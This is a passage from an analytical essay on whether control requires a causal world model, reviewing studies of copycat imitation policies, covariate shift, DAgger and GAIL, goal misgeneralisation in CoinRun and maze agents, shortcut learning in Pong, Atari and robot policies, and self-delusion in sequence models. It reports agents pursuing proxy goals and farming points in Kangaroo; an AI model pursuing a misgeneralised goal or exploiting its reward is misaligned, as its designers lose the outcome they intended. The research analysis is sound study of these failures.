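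The elaborate systems also seemed to rely mainly on the car's own motion. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but the paths it planned were hardly worse. It planned absurd paths when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

The speed and acceleration in these recordings come from a human driver. When the car is already slowing down, the driver has usually seen something ahead, so the car's motion is informative in the same way as the brake light. If Ego-MLP had to drive, a pedestrian stepping into the road would not change its input. Ego-MLP never drove, so its scores can't show that driving is possible without perception, let alone without a causal model.

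### Do newer policies still copy?

Not all newer imitation learners fail this way. In 2025, *GABRIL* still treated the copycat problem as unsolved and noted that its own method doesn't address it. But *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported that one popular type of robot policy has the opposite fault.

A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in stages until a plausible sequence of actions is left. Older regression policies output a single best estimate. Torne and colleagues compared the two types on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions depend more on the previous action than the expert's do.

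The regression policies had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. The diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, meaning their actions depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Torne and colleagues then trained diffusion policies to predict both past and future actions. This brought the ratio close to 1, and success rates went up.

Wen and colleagues improved their policies by removing information about past actions, while Torne and colleagues improved theirs by preserving it. The two results are compatible if a good imitator should depend on the past about as much as its expert does. In that case, the previous action isn't inherently a spurious correlate. If a robot is halfway through passing an obstacle on the left, for example, that is a good reason for it to continue on the left.

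Diffusion policies could have these low ratios even if they make full use of their history, because they choose at random among plausible actions, which makes their actions harder to predict.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that the network design used by Torne and colleagues performs unusually badly with long histories. With another design and enough demonstrations, a long history often did little harm, and it helped on tasks that needed memory. Their policies already predicted past actions, but some still failed. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies. The evidence for copying is therefore strongest for the regression policies of 2019 and 2020.

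### Covariate shift as a rival diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned policies rely too heavily on their own past actions, but they deny that the problem is causal. They argue that a policy's actions affect its later inputs, and that this feedback causes covariate shift, which changes how often each input occurs but not the right response to it.

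Feedback can turn a small error rate into many mistakes. Suppose a policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, and a drive lasts T steps. If errors didn't spread, the policy would make about Tε of them. With feedback, the worst case grows in proportion to T²ε. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, so a policy that acts correctly in 99% of the expert's situations could be wrong at every step of its own drive.

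Spencer and colleagues distinguish three degrees of difficulty:

- **Easy.** The network is able to represent the expert's rule exactly. With enough data, ordinary cloning recovers it.
- **Hard.** The network can't represent the rule, and the expert never visits some of the states that the imitator reaches. Errors can then compound in the worst way unless the expert gives further help.
- **"Goldilocks".** The network can't represent the rule, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. If the imitator enters no state more than five times as often as the expert, the worst case in the example above falls from 100 wrong steps to 5.

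They report that the commonly used benchmarks are all easy in this sense and that plain cloning does very well on them. They think many real problems are of the Goldilocks kind, which they propose to solve with recorded demonstrations and a simulator.

Spencer and colleagues object to the causal diagnosis over its use of the word "confounder", which normally refers to a common cause that makes observation misleading, like Cheryl's potassium deficiency. A confounder would make P(a | s), the probability of the expert's action a in state s, differ from P(a | do(s)). They say that all the variables in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues are observed, so the two probabilities are the same and there is no true confounder. Cloning would then find the expert's rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation.

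The braking example supports them as long as the imitator can see the pedestrian clearly. Step 41 is the only step in the recording where a pedestrian is in the road, the brake has been off until then, and the expert brakes. Enough recordings will contain many such steps, and a flexible network will learn to brake in them. A network that copies the previous action has probably had too few examples to learn the exception.

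The result is different if the expert sees something that the imitator doesn't. Suppose the imitator's camera misreads 5% of frames at random, while the expert sees perfectly. The brake was off just before 90 of the 100 steps, and the expert brakes in only one of those 90. Over these 90 steps, the imitator's image correctly shows a pedestrian 0.95 times on average and wrongly shows one 89 × 0.05 = 4.45 times. When it shows one, the probability that the expert brakes is therefore 0.95/5.40, or about 0.18, so the best prediction is "don't brake", however much data the imitator has. A policy that always makes the best prediction from the image and the previous brake state matches the expert in about 98.5% of steps but never starts to brake.

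Now suppose someone keeps the brake off before every step and then asks the expert what to do. The pedestrian is present in 10 of the 100 steps, so the image correctly shows one 9.5 times and wrongly shows one 4.5 times. When the image shows a pedestrian, the expert would now brake with probability 9.5/14, or about 0.68, so the best response is to brake. An imitator that has never touched the brake is in this second situation, but it learned the best response for the first.

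Here the pedestrian is a true confounder, because it affects both the expert's previous action and the next one, and the imitator can't see it reliably. Spencer and colleagues accept that such a hidden cause would ruin cloning even with unlimited data. Researchers could therefore test the two diagnoses by keeping the imitator's inputs the same, adding demonstrations that cover the relevant situations and seeing whether the failures disappear. If they do, the imitator lacked data. If they persist, either the expert has information that the imitator lacks or the network can't represent the expert's rule. Trying a larger network, and then supplying the missing information, would help separate these explanations.

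Existing experiments give a mixed answer. Some of de Haan and colleagues' confounded policies caught up when given many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Others failed completely, though they might have needed still more. Agarwal and colleagues' results also point to a shortage of data. In two tasks that need little memory, long histories reduced success when demonstrations were scarce, but reduced it less as the number of demonstrations grew. In a task where the robot had to push a block to the centre and then back to where it started, policies with long histories did badly when trained on the smallest dataset and well on the larger ones. When these policies failed, they usually failed at pushing. Those that managed to push the block back usually remembered where it belonged. Agarwal and colleagues speculate that the policies overfitted the small dataset and then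 suffered from covariate shift.

The failures to restart in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain by a shortage of data, because they became more common as the hours of data increased. Spencer and colleagues could reply that the extra hours weren't varied enough to cover every situation. A hidden cause is also plausible, because the expert was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the imitator had one image. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

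Wen and colleagues argue that their copycats hadn't overfitted, because access to past observations improved their predictions on held-out demonstrations. This is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' claim that the errors are unevenly distributed. The copying policy in the braking example makes only two errors in 100 steps, but one comes just when the car has to start braking.

If Spencer and colleagues are right, a learner that only predicts could drive well after seeing enough of the right examples, and the brake-light car's failure is no evidence that driving requires causal understanding. If hidden causes are responsible for the failures, prediction alone will not be enough, and the learner will need some information about interventions.

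### What an imitator has to know

Even then, the learner needs only limited causal information. De Haan and colleagues prove that a learner must have the correct causal graph if it gives the expert's response under every intervention on the observed variables. But the only arrows it has to get right are those from the observed variables to the expert's action. With n variables there are 2^n possible graphs, each showing which variables the expert responds to.

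A policy that responds to every possible input as the expert does must depend on the same parts of the input, except in unusual cases that the proof rules out by assumption. So having the correct graph in this sense means little more than having learned the expert's rule.

In Pong, their method correctly classified the ball and the paddles as causes of the expert's action and the number in the corner as irrelevant. A policy that uses that causal graph might still have no information about how the ball will bounce or what moving the paddle will do.

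Conversely, a learner can know how the environment works without knowing what causes the expert's actions. It might have a perfect simulator of the car and know that pressing the brake pedal turns on the dashboard light, but still not know whether the expert looks at the light, as a cautious driver might to check that the brakes are working. Because these two kinds of knowledge are separate, a failure caused by not knowing why the expert acts is not evidence that a driver needs to know how the environment works.

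### Imitators that drive well

Defenders of the no-model view would do better to cite imitators that succeed. Codevilla and colleagues' policy is a good candidate because it drove the simulated car itself. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a serious collision.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
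| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

On empty streets, the network drove competently under training conditions and kept most of that competence in a different town and weather. It had no component for predicting the next state. It converted one image, the car's speed and a command into steering, throttle and braking, and during training it also estimated its current speed. This is much better evidence for control without a world model than a car that runs into pedestrians, because the argument's first premise is that the policy performs well, and on empty streets it does.

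The second premise, that the policy lacks the relevant causal model, is less certain. Bush and colleagues found plans inside a Sokoban network whose design included no planner, so the driving network's design alone doesn't show what it learned. The driving network had no memory of earlier frames, though, so it had little chance to track how other road users were moving. That may be one reason its success rate fell sharply in traffic, where a driver has to anticipate what others will do. But other kinds of system, including some with extra supervision about the scene, also did badly in traffic.

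Richens and Everitt could accept the empty-street result, because a new town and new weather are far fewer changes than their theorem requires. They could also point out that the expert program had an exact map and the location of everything, and planned its routes with a search algorithm. As with Brooks's robot, much of the knowledge behind the behaviour was outside the controller. The imitator could drive without a map or route planner partly because the program it copied had both.

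## Learners that succeed in training by following the wrong feature

Codevilla and colleagues' driving network learned by copying a competent program. A reinforcement learner has no expert to copy, so if it scores well in training, the first premise of the argument from shortcut policies, that the policy succeeds at control, is true for those conditions. The dispute is about the second premise, that the policy lacks the relevant causal model.

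### CoinRun and the moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game for measuring how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of each level and a coin, the only source of reward, at the far right. Between them are obstacles and moving enemies that kill the character on contact. A program generates the levels, so the designers could supply as many as they wanted. With enough levels and training time, their agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels.

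In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay beside the wall at the right end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it. If the best possible policy would collect nearly every coin, the agent's regret rose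 from almost nothing to about 40 coins per hundred levels.

An agent that runs to the end may have learned either to move right or to head for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent also had a second learned component, a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Training uses these estimates to adjust the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of levels with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the policy moved the agent on through it. The policy and the critic therefore relied on different features.

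The agent could still get past obstacles after the change. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which it stops doing anything sensible. They propose telling the two apart by comparing how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable they would be if it were following an arbitrary rule, averaged over many rules. In a small grid world, one policy kept going to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For another policy, which got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the only evidence for CoinRun is that the agent kept reaching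 the end.

Other games produced similar failures. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

### Pong without the ball

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents can learn to win by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

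They noticed this in an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and they then convert the network into a decision tree. In a Pong position they examined, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

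The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the height of its paddle is a very good indicator of the ball's height. In 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the correlation between the two was 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may have been the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

To test this explanation, researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks that play from the screen image. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for a sensible player, but these maps don't show how the network uses each object.

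Freezing the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent is a better test than hiding the opponent. A network that has never seen a screen without a second paddle might fail for some other reason, whereas freezing the opponent leaves everything visible and mainly breaks the link between its paddle and the ball. In a later study from the same group, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six types of agent. The average score of agents trained with PPO, a widely used method, fell from 18 to −15, equivalent to going from a 21–3 win to a 6–21 loss. Four other types also went from winning to losing.

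The sixth type, IMPALA, scored 9 in the ordinary game and 6 against the frozen opponent. It was a weaker player, but it evidently didn't depend on the opponent's paddle to the same extent. An agent therefore doesn't have to learn the shortcut to earn reward in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from their readable agent's list of objects. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original. It could also play against the invisible opponent, so the ball provided enough information without the opponent's paddle.

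It is harder to tell which skills survived in Pong than in CoinRun. An agent that lines its paddle up perfectly with a frozen opponent still controls the paddle well, but it would score no better than if it had lost that control.

### Easier versions of Atari games

Blüml and colleagues extended the idea to other Atari games. They altered the games' memory to produce variations that should be no harder for a person, and tested agents that had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent did worse overall on the variations. These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

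| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Boxing: the boxers swap positions | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Breakout: all the blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
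| Kangaroo: there are no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The learning method seems to matter less than what is changed in the game. In Breakout, for instance, all three agents did fairly well with red blocks but not with a red paddle and ball.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited more than 120 people through an online platform. Each played one original game and then one variation of it. People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Across the same 15 variations, even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 games. The researchers chose these variations because most agents did badly at them and they expected people to do well, so the comparison shows that changes that help people can greatly lower an agent's score, but not how often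 this happens.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results support this for Pong, where they identified the feature the agents relied on and broke its connection with the ball. Many of the other failures have more ordinary explanations. After the colour change in Breakout, the network may be unable to find the ball, and a person who couldn't see the ball would also play badly, however well they understood how it bounces. People also have years of experience with objects that change colour, whereas the agents have seen only one version of one game.

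In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive child, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total. Agents learned to stay there and punch. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' main source of points, so a score of zero doesn't show that they failed to learn what the reward favoured. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, their readable agent completed the level.

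Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels were unaffected by changes of colour, and those that choose actions with a decision tree lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. IMPALA's scores fell on the variations, but from such a high level that its overall average stayed above that of the expert human players whose scores Blüml and colleagues used for comparison.

### Robots that do the wrong task

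Robot policies can also pass their usual tests by relying on the wrong feature. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. They learn mainly by imitation, but researchers test them by letting them act, so high scores show that they perform well under training conditions. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as picking up a particular object, several succeed more than 95% of the time.

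Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of the ten policies they tested:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
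| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4 | 77.1 | 72.3 |

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT often ignored the instruction, even though it seems to cope quite well with new wordings. When they left the instruction blank, its success rate barely changed on tasks that involve fetching a particular object, so the scene alone must have been enough to identify the task. They then kept the scene and changed the target, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

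A policy can withstand a shift by ignoring the variable that changed, as long as the right action stays the same. Richens and Everitt exclude such cases from their theorem by requiring that no single policy be best under all conditions. Changing the target in an instruction meets that requirement, but rewording the instruction does not.

Fei and colleagues also found that adding extra objects made little difference to several policies, including π0, but moving the target made success rates drop sharply. They conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was instead of learning to recognise it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) goes further and attributes most success rates above 90% to rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set.

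When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies were not just replaying a memorised movement. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time by using the camera on the robot's wrist. These policies can therefore still guide the hand at close range, even though they depend too much on where objects usually are.

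In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a shortcut on a real robot. They gave π0 additional training on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own viewpoint and its own instruction, so the policy could infer the task from the viewpoint without using the instruction.

When the researchers gave the robot the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. It succeeded in only 20% of tests with mismatched instructions and viewpoints. Observers also rated how strongly it tended to perform the task paired with the viewpoint, and the average rating was 0.6, where 0 meant no sign of the shortcut.

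Large robot datasets may contain such correlations by accident, because they combine recordings from many laboratories with different cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on one such dataset. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the dataset. This suggests that the policies followed something in the scene rather than the instruction, but Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified which features policies use in such large datasets.

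Policies from 2026 do much better on the changed LIBERO tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. When the starting pose is changed, its policy succeeds 96.2% of the time, while the best of the ten policies in the 2025 tests succeeded 50.3% of the time. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain unresolved. The *ΔWAM* figures come from its developers, who trained the policy on the benchmark's official demonstrations. They are evidence of robustness only if those demonstrations didn't already contain the changes in the test.

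*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) proposes comparing each policy with its own performance on undisturbed tasks. By that kind of measure, the new policy kept about 89% of its success rate overall. π0 kept only 17% when the camera moved and 7% when the arm started in a different pose.

The new policy is a "world action model", which learns to predict future observations as well as actions. π0.5, a successor to π0 without such a component, is only 2.1 points behind, so this prediction may not explain the new policy's robustness. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) also shows that results can depend heavily on the underlying network. With one network, its method solved 71 changed-camera tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With another network, the numbers were 31 and 28.

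### What the policies know about causes

The policies in these cases may have no causal model and succeed in training without one, or they may have learned many causal relations correctly and got a single one wrong. On the second reading, the CoinRun agent would have learned about gaps, enemies and jumping, and be wrong only about where reward comes from. Langosco and colleagues lean towards this reading, saying that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward.

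But in the training levels, moving right did bring reward. If a programmer had made the character stop halfway, it would have earned nothing, and if the programmer had made it go to the end, it would have earned 10 points, so the probability of reward given do(go to the end) was close to 1. The agent learned to use this relation by acting, which counts as narrow causal learning by Woodward's standard.

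Going to the end of the level led to reward in training only because the coin was always there. Reward depends on both the character's position and the coin's, but the coin's position never varied, so the agent had no opportunity to learn that it mattered. The agent's causal information was accurate for the training levels but incomplete. Once the coin moves, the probability of reward given do(go to the end) falls to the chance that the coin lies along the way.

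Pong is similar in one respect, since lining up with the opponent's paddle did help the agent win points in training. But the paddle's position is an effect of the ball's position, so moving the opponent's paddle by hand would not move the ball.

The robot policies had even less causal information. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the viewpoint and the instruction were correlated because of how the researchers had arranged the recordings. The policy learned from those recordings without trying any actions itself, so it could not learn that changing the viewpoint doesn't change the instructed task.

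The second reading also assumes that surviving skills reveal causal knowledge. They do in the modest sense that the agent relies on the right features. The CoinRun agent jumps when there is something to jump over, even in levels it has never seen, but it might do this without predicting where it will land. A rule such as "jump when a gap is near" could be enough, just as Brooks's robot avoids people without predicting their movements.

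Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot show whether the CoinRun agent predicts the results of its jumps, because the agent pursues only one kind of goal and cannot recover from falling into lava. Changing how far the character can jump would not show this either, because even an agent with an accurate model of the old jump would misjudge the new one. Researchers would have to look inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban player, and check whether it represents the result of a jump before the agent makes it.

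In the experiment with the permeable wall, the policy moved the agent to the right, while the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. If the agent had one false belief about the source of reward, we would expect both the policy and the critic to reflect it. The result is another reason for caution about describing the agent as "wrong about a single relation".

Both readings are therefore too simple, but the argument from shortcut policies doesn't depend on either. It requires only a policy that does well in training without some causal information that its critics consider essential. The CoinRun agent did well without learning that reward depends on the coin, and the Pong agents did well while relying on the opponent's paddle. These are good counterexamples to the claim that training competence requires knowing what determines the right action or the reward, but they don't refute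 the corresponding claim about robust competence.

### When the goal itself is ambiguous

One could object that moving the coin changes the task. In every training level, "collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience indicated that the designers meant the coin. If the agent learned to go right, and still goes right after the coin has moved, then perhaps it has generalised well and the designers are now judging it by a different standard. Its failure would then show that the goal was ambiguous, not that the agent lacked causal knowledge.

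Langosco and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say the training levels underspecify the relation between states and reward, so the failure is unavoidable unless the learning method happens to favour the intended goal. The objection is even more persuasive in the maze with the yellow line. An agent trained only on that maze has no way to know whether its designers care about yellow things or about lines, and a person in the same position could only guess.

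Ambiguity about a goal can itself be a lack of causal knowledge. The reward in CoinRun is part of the environment, and whether it depends on the coin or on the end of the level is a question about what causes it. A causal influence diagram of the kind Richens and Everitt use would show the dependence on the coin as an arrow from the coin's position to the agent's utility. The agent lacked the information that this arrow represents, whether we describe its problem as ignorance of the goal or of a cause.

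This reply seems right, but it makes the failure less damning. Even a perfect causal reasoner couldn't have learned the answer from the training levels, just as nobody could tell from the greenhouse records whether the lamp affected the vent. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels without rewards, and learned to go for the coin. The agent could learn from the new levels that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places, but without rewards it couldn't learn which one mattered. Its preference for the coin must have come from the learning method or from some other assumption.

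An agent that recognised the ambiguity could still have satisfied both possible goals in many levels, with little extra effort, by collecting the coin and then going on to the end. The CoinRun agent ran past coins that were within easy reach. This shows that it did not allow for both goals, although nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

The objection also doesn't cover every case. When the opponent in Pong freezes, the rules and the reward stay the same. The agent loses by the same standard it had learned to satisfy, so a change of goal can't explain its failure.

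In another example, from Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests. It receives a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

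Every reward in training came from opening a chest and none from picking up a key, so the goal was not ambiguous in the way it was in CoinRun. The agent learned to collect keys, but it acted as if it had not learned that keys are useful only for opening chests.

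## Whether acting in the world and varied data remove the confusion

The agent that hoarded keys never had a key to spare during training. It may have been unable to learn what keys are for, or its training may have contained nothing that could teach it. Every shortcut policy raises the same question of whether the learner or the data caused the shortcut. A shortcut caused by the learner would be evidence about the limits of control without a causal model, while the same learner should drop one caused by the data once it gets better data. Researchers have tried to provide better data by letting learners act for themselves and by varying the training data.

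### Searching for the causes of the expert's action

De Haan and colleagues treat causal confusion as a search problem in which the imitator has to find out which of its input variables cause the expert's action. If the braking car's inputs are the pedestrian and the light, there are four possible answers: both, the pedestrian alone, the light alone, and neither.

They first train a single network to act as a different policy for each candidate. Each training example comes with a random list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each variable. The network receives the list and each variable multiplied by its entry, so a zero hides that variable. The policy for list G is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. After training, changing the list changes which variables the policy can use. With the list (1, 0), the car's policy receives the variable for the pedestrian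 but not the one for the light.

Prediction error on the recordings can't identify the right list, because the light helps to predict the expert, so the next step is to intervene. In one version, the learner picks a list, lets the matching policy act for a whole episode and records the total reward. A car that relies on the light runs into pedestrians and scores badly. With two variables the learner could try all four lists, but with 30 there are over a billion, so the method assumes that each variable adds a fixed amount to a list's score. It estimates those amounts by linear regression, tries promising lists more often and keeps the best one.

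In the other version, the learner asks the expert what to do in selected states. It collects states by running a mixture of the policies and picks those where the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. It then scores each policy by how well it matches the expert's answers.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, de Haan and colleagues' method came close to the reward of an imitator without the misleading variable after running its policies for tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needed about 1,500. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the imitator when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours their method because its learner receives the true reward at the end of each episode, while GAIL never does.

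On both MountainCar and Hopper, the search kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Asking the expert closed only part of the gap on these tasks and did not work for the three Atari games. Running the policies helped in all three.

The method needs *disentangled* inputs, meaning that each variable is either a cause or irrelevant, not a mixture of the two. Pixels don't meet this condition, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that tend to capture separate features. To test how much this matters, they scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained a bit of the others. Scrambling lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of running policies, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. So the search works best when another method has already separated the inputs into suitable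 variables.

### DAgger

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced a method that needs no list of variables. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and return to step 2.

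Consider again the 100-step drive with a pedestrian in the road for ten steps and a camera that misreads 5% of frames. The policy that makes the best prediction from the image and the previous brake state never starts to brake. When it drives, the brake is therefore off before every step, and the expert says afterwards that they would have braked in ten of them. The table shows how often two simple rules agree with the expert:

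| Rule | Recording | Policy's own drive | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous action | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 188 of 200 |
| Brake if the image shows a pedestrian | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 190 of 200 |

After one round, copying is no longer the better predictor. A learner that uses both inputs also improves. When the brake has been off and the image shows a pedestrian, the expert brakes with probability 0.18 in the recording but about 0.54 in the combined data, so the best prediction is now "brake".

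The learner's own mistakes produced the examples in which copying the previous action fails, so nobody had to identify that action as misleading. If the learner picks up another habit that causes mistakes on the road, the next round will produce examples against that habit too.

The expert has to do a lot of work, however. De Haan and colleagues found that when the input included the previous action, DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match their own method. They also point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

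### When acting leaves the correlate in place

GAIL's imitators also act during training. De Haan and colleagues found that these imitators learned about equally well with and without the previous action in their input, and concluded that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) changed the input after training and reached the opposite conclusion in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*.

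In one test, they trained GAIL with the previous action in its input and then replaced it with random noise. In another, they added a flag that switched on whenever the robot exceeded a certain speed, and left it off during the test. They compared GAIL alone with a version that plans before each move:

| Average reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, nothing added | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
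| GAIL, previous action replaced with noise | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |
| GAIL, speed flag left off | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |
| With planning, previous action replaced with noise | 1,717 | 3,890 | 3,891 |
| With planning, speed flag left off | 3,642 | 5,465 | 4,527 |

The two papers are compatible. De Haan and colleagues tested whether a correlate does harm while it remains reliable, and Qi and colleagues tested what happens when it becomes unreliable. Throughout training, the flag matched the robot's speed however the robot moved, so the robot could never learn by acting that the flag was unnecessary. In the brake-light car, by contrast, the link between the light and the hazard breaks as soon as the learner drives.

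The noise test is less informative than the flag test. A network may fail the noise test simply because it has never received random numbers in that input, whereas it has often received the value "off".

The planner takes candidate actions from the imitator, simulates the results of each and carries out the most promising one. Its success supports the view that a world model makes control more robust, even when the policy is flawed. But Qi and colleagues gave the planner the training simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner without a simulator has to acquire a world model.

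### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Acting and observing the results can make a learner more confused. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens in sequence models, which predict the next item from the earlier ones, as language models do. If such a model learns from records of an expert's actions and their results, people can use it as an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts.

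Their example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. If the expert opens box 1, an observer can infer that the prize is there, and a model trained on records of the expert's choices makes the same inference. But when the model has to choose the box, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it picks box 1 and treats this as the expert's choice, it will assign a probability of 1 to finding the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

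The model has used P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened), which is 1, instead of P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)), which is 0.5. The prize's location is a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the result, as potassium deficiency was of Cheryl's bananas and migraines. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

Opening the box corrects the mistake at once, but noisy results may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of two slot machines pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The expert knows which is better and plays it 90% of the time. The model begins with no idea which is better, plays machine 1 and keeps losing. The table gives the probability it assigns to machine 1 being the better one:

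| Losses in a row on machine 1 | Own choices treated as evidence | Own choices treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.23 |

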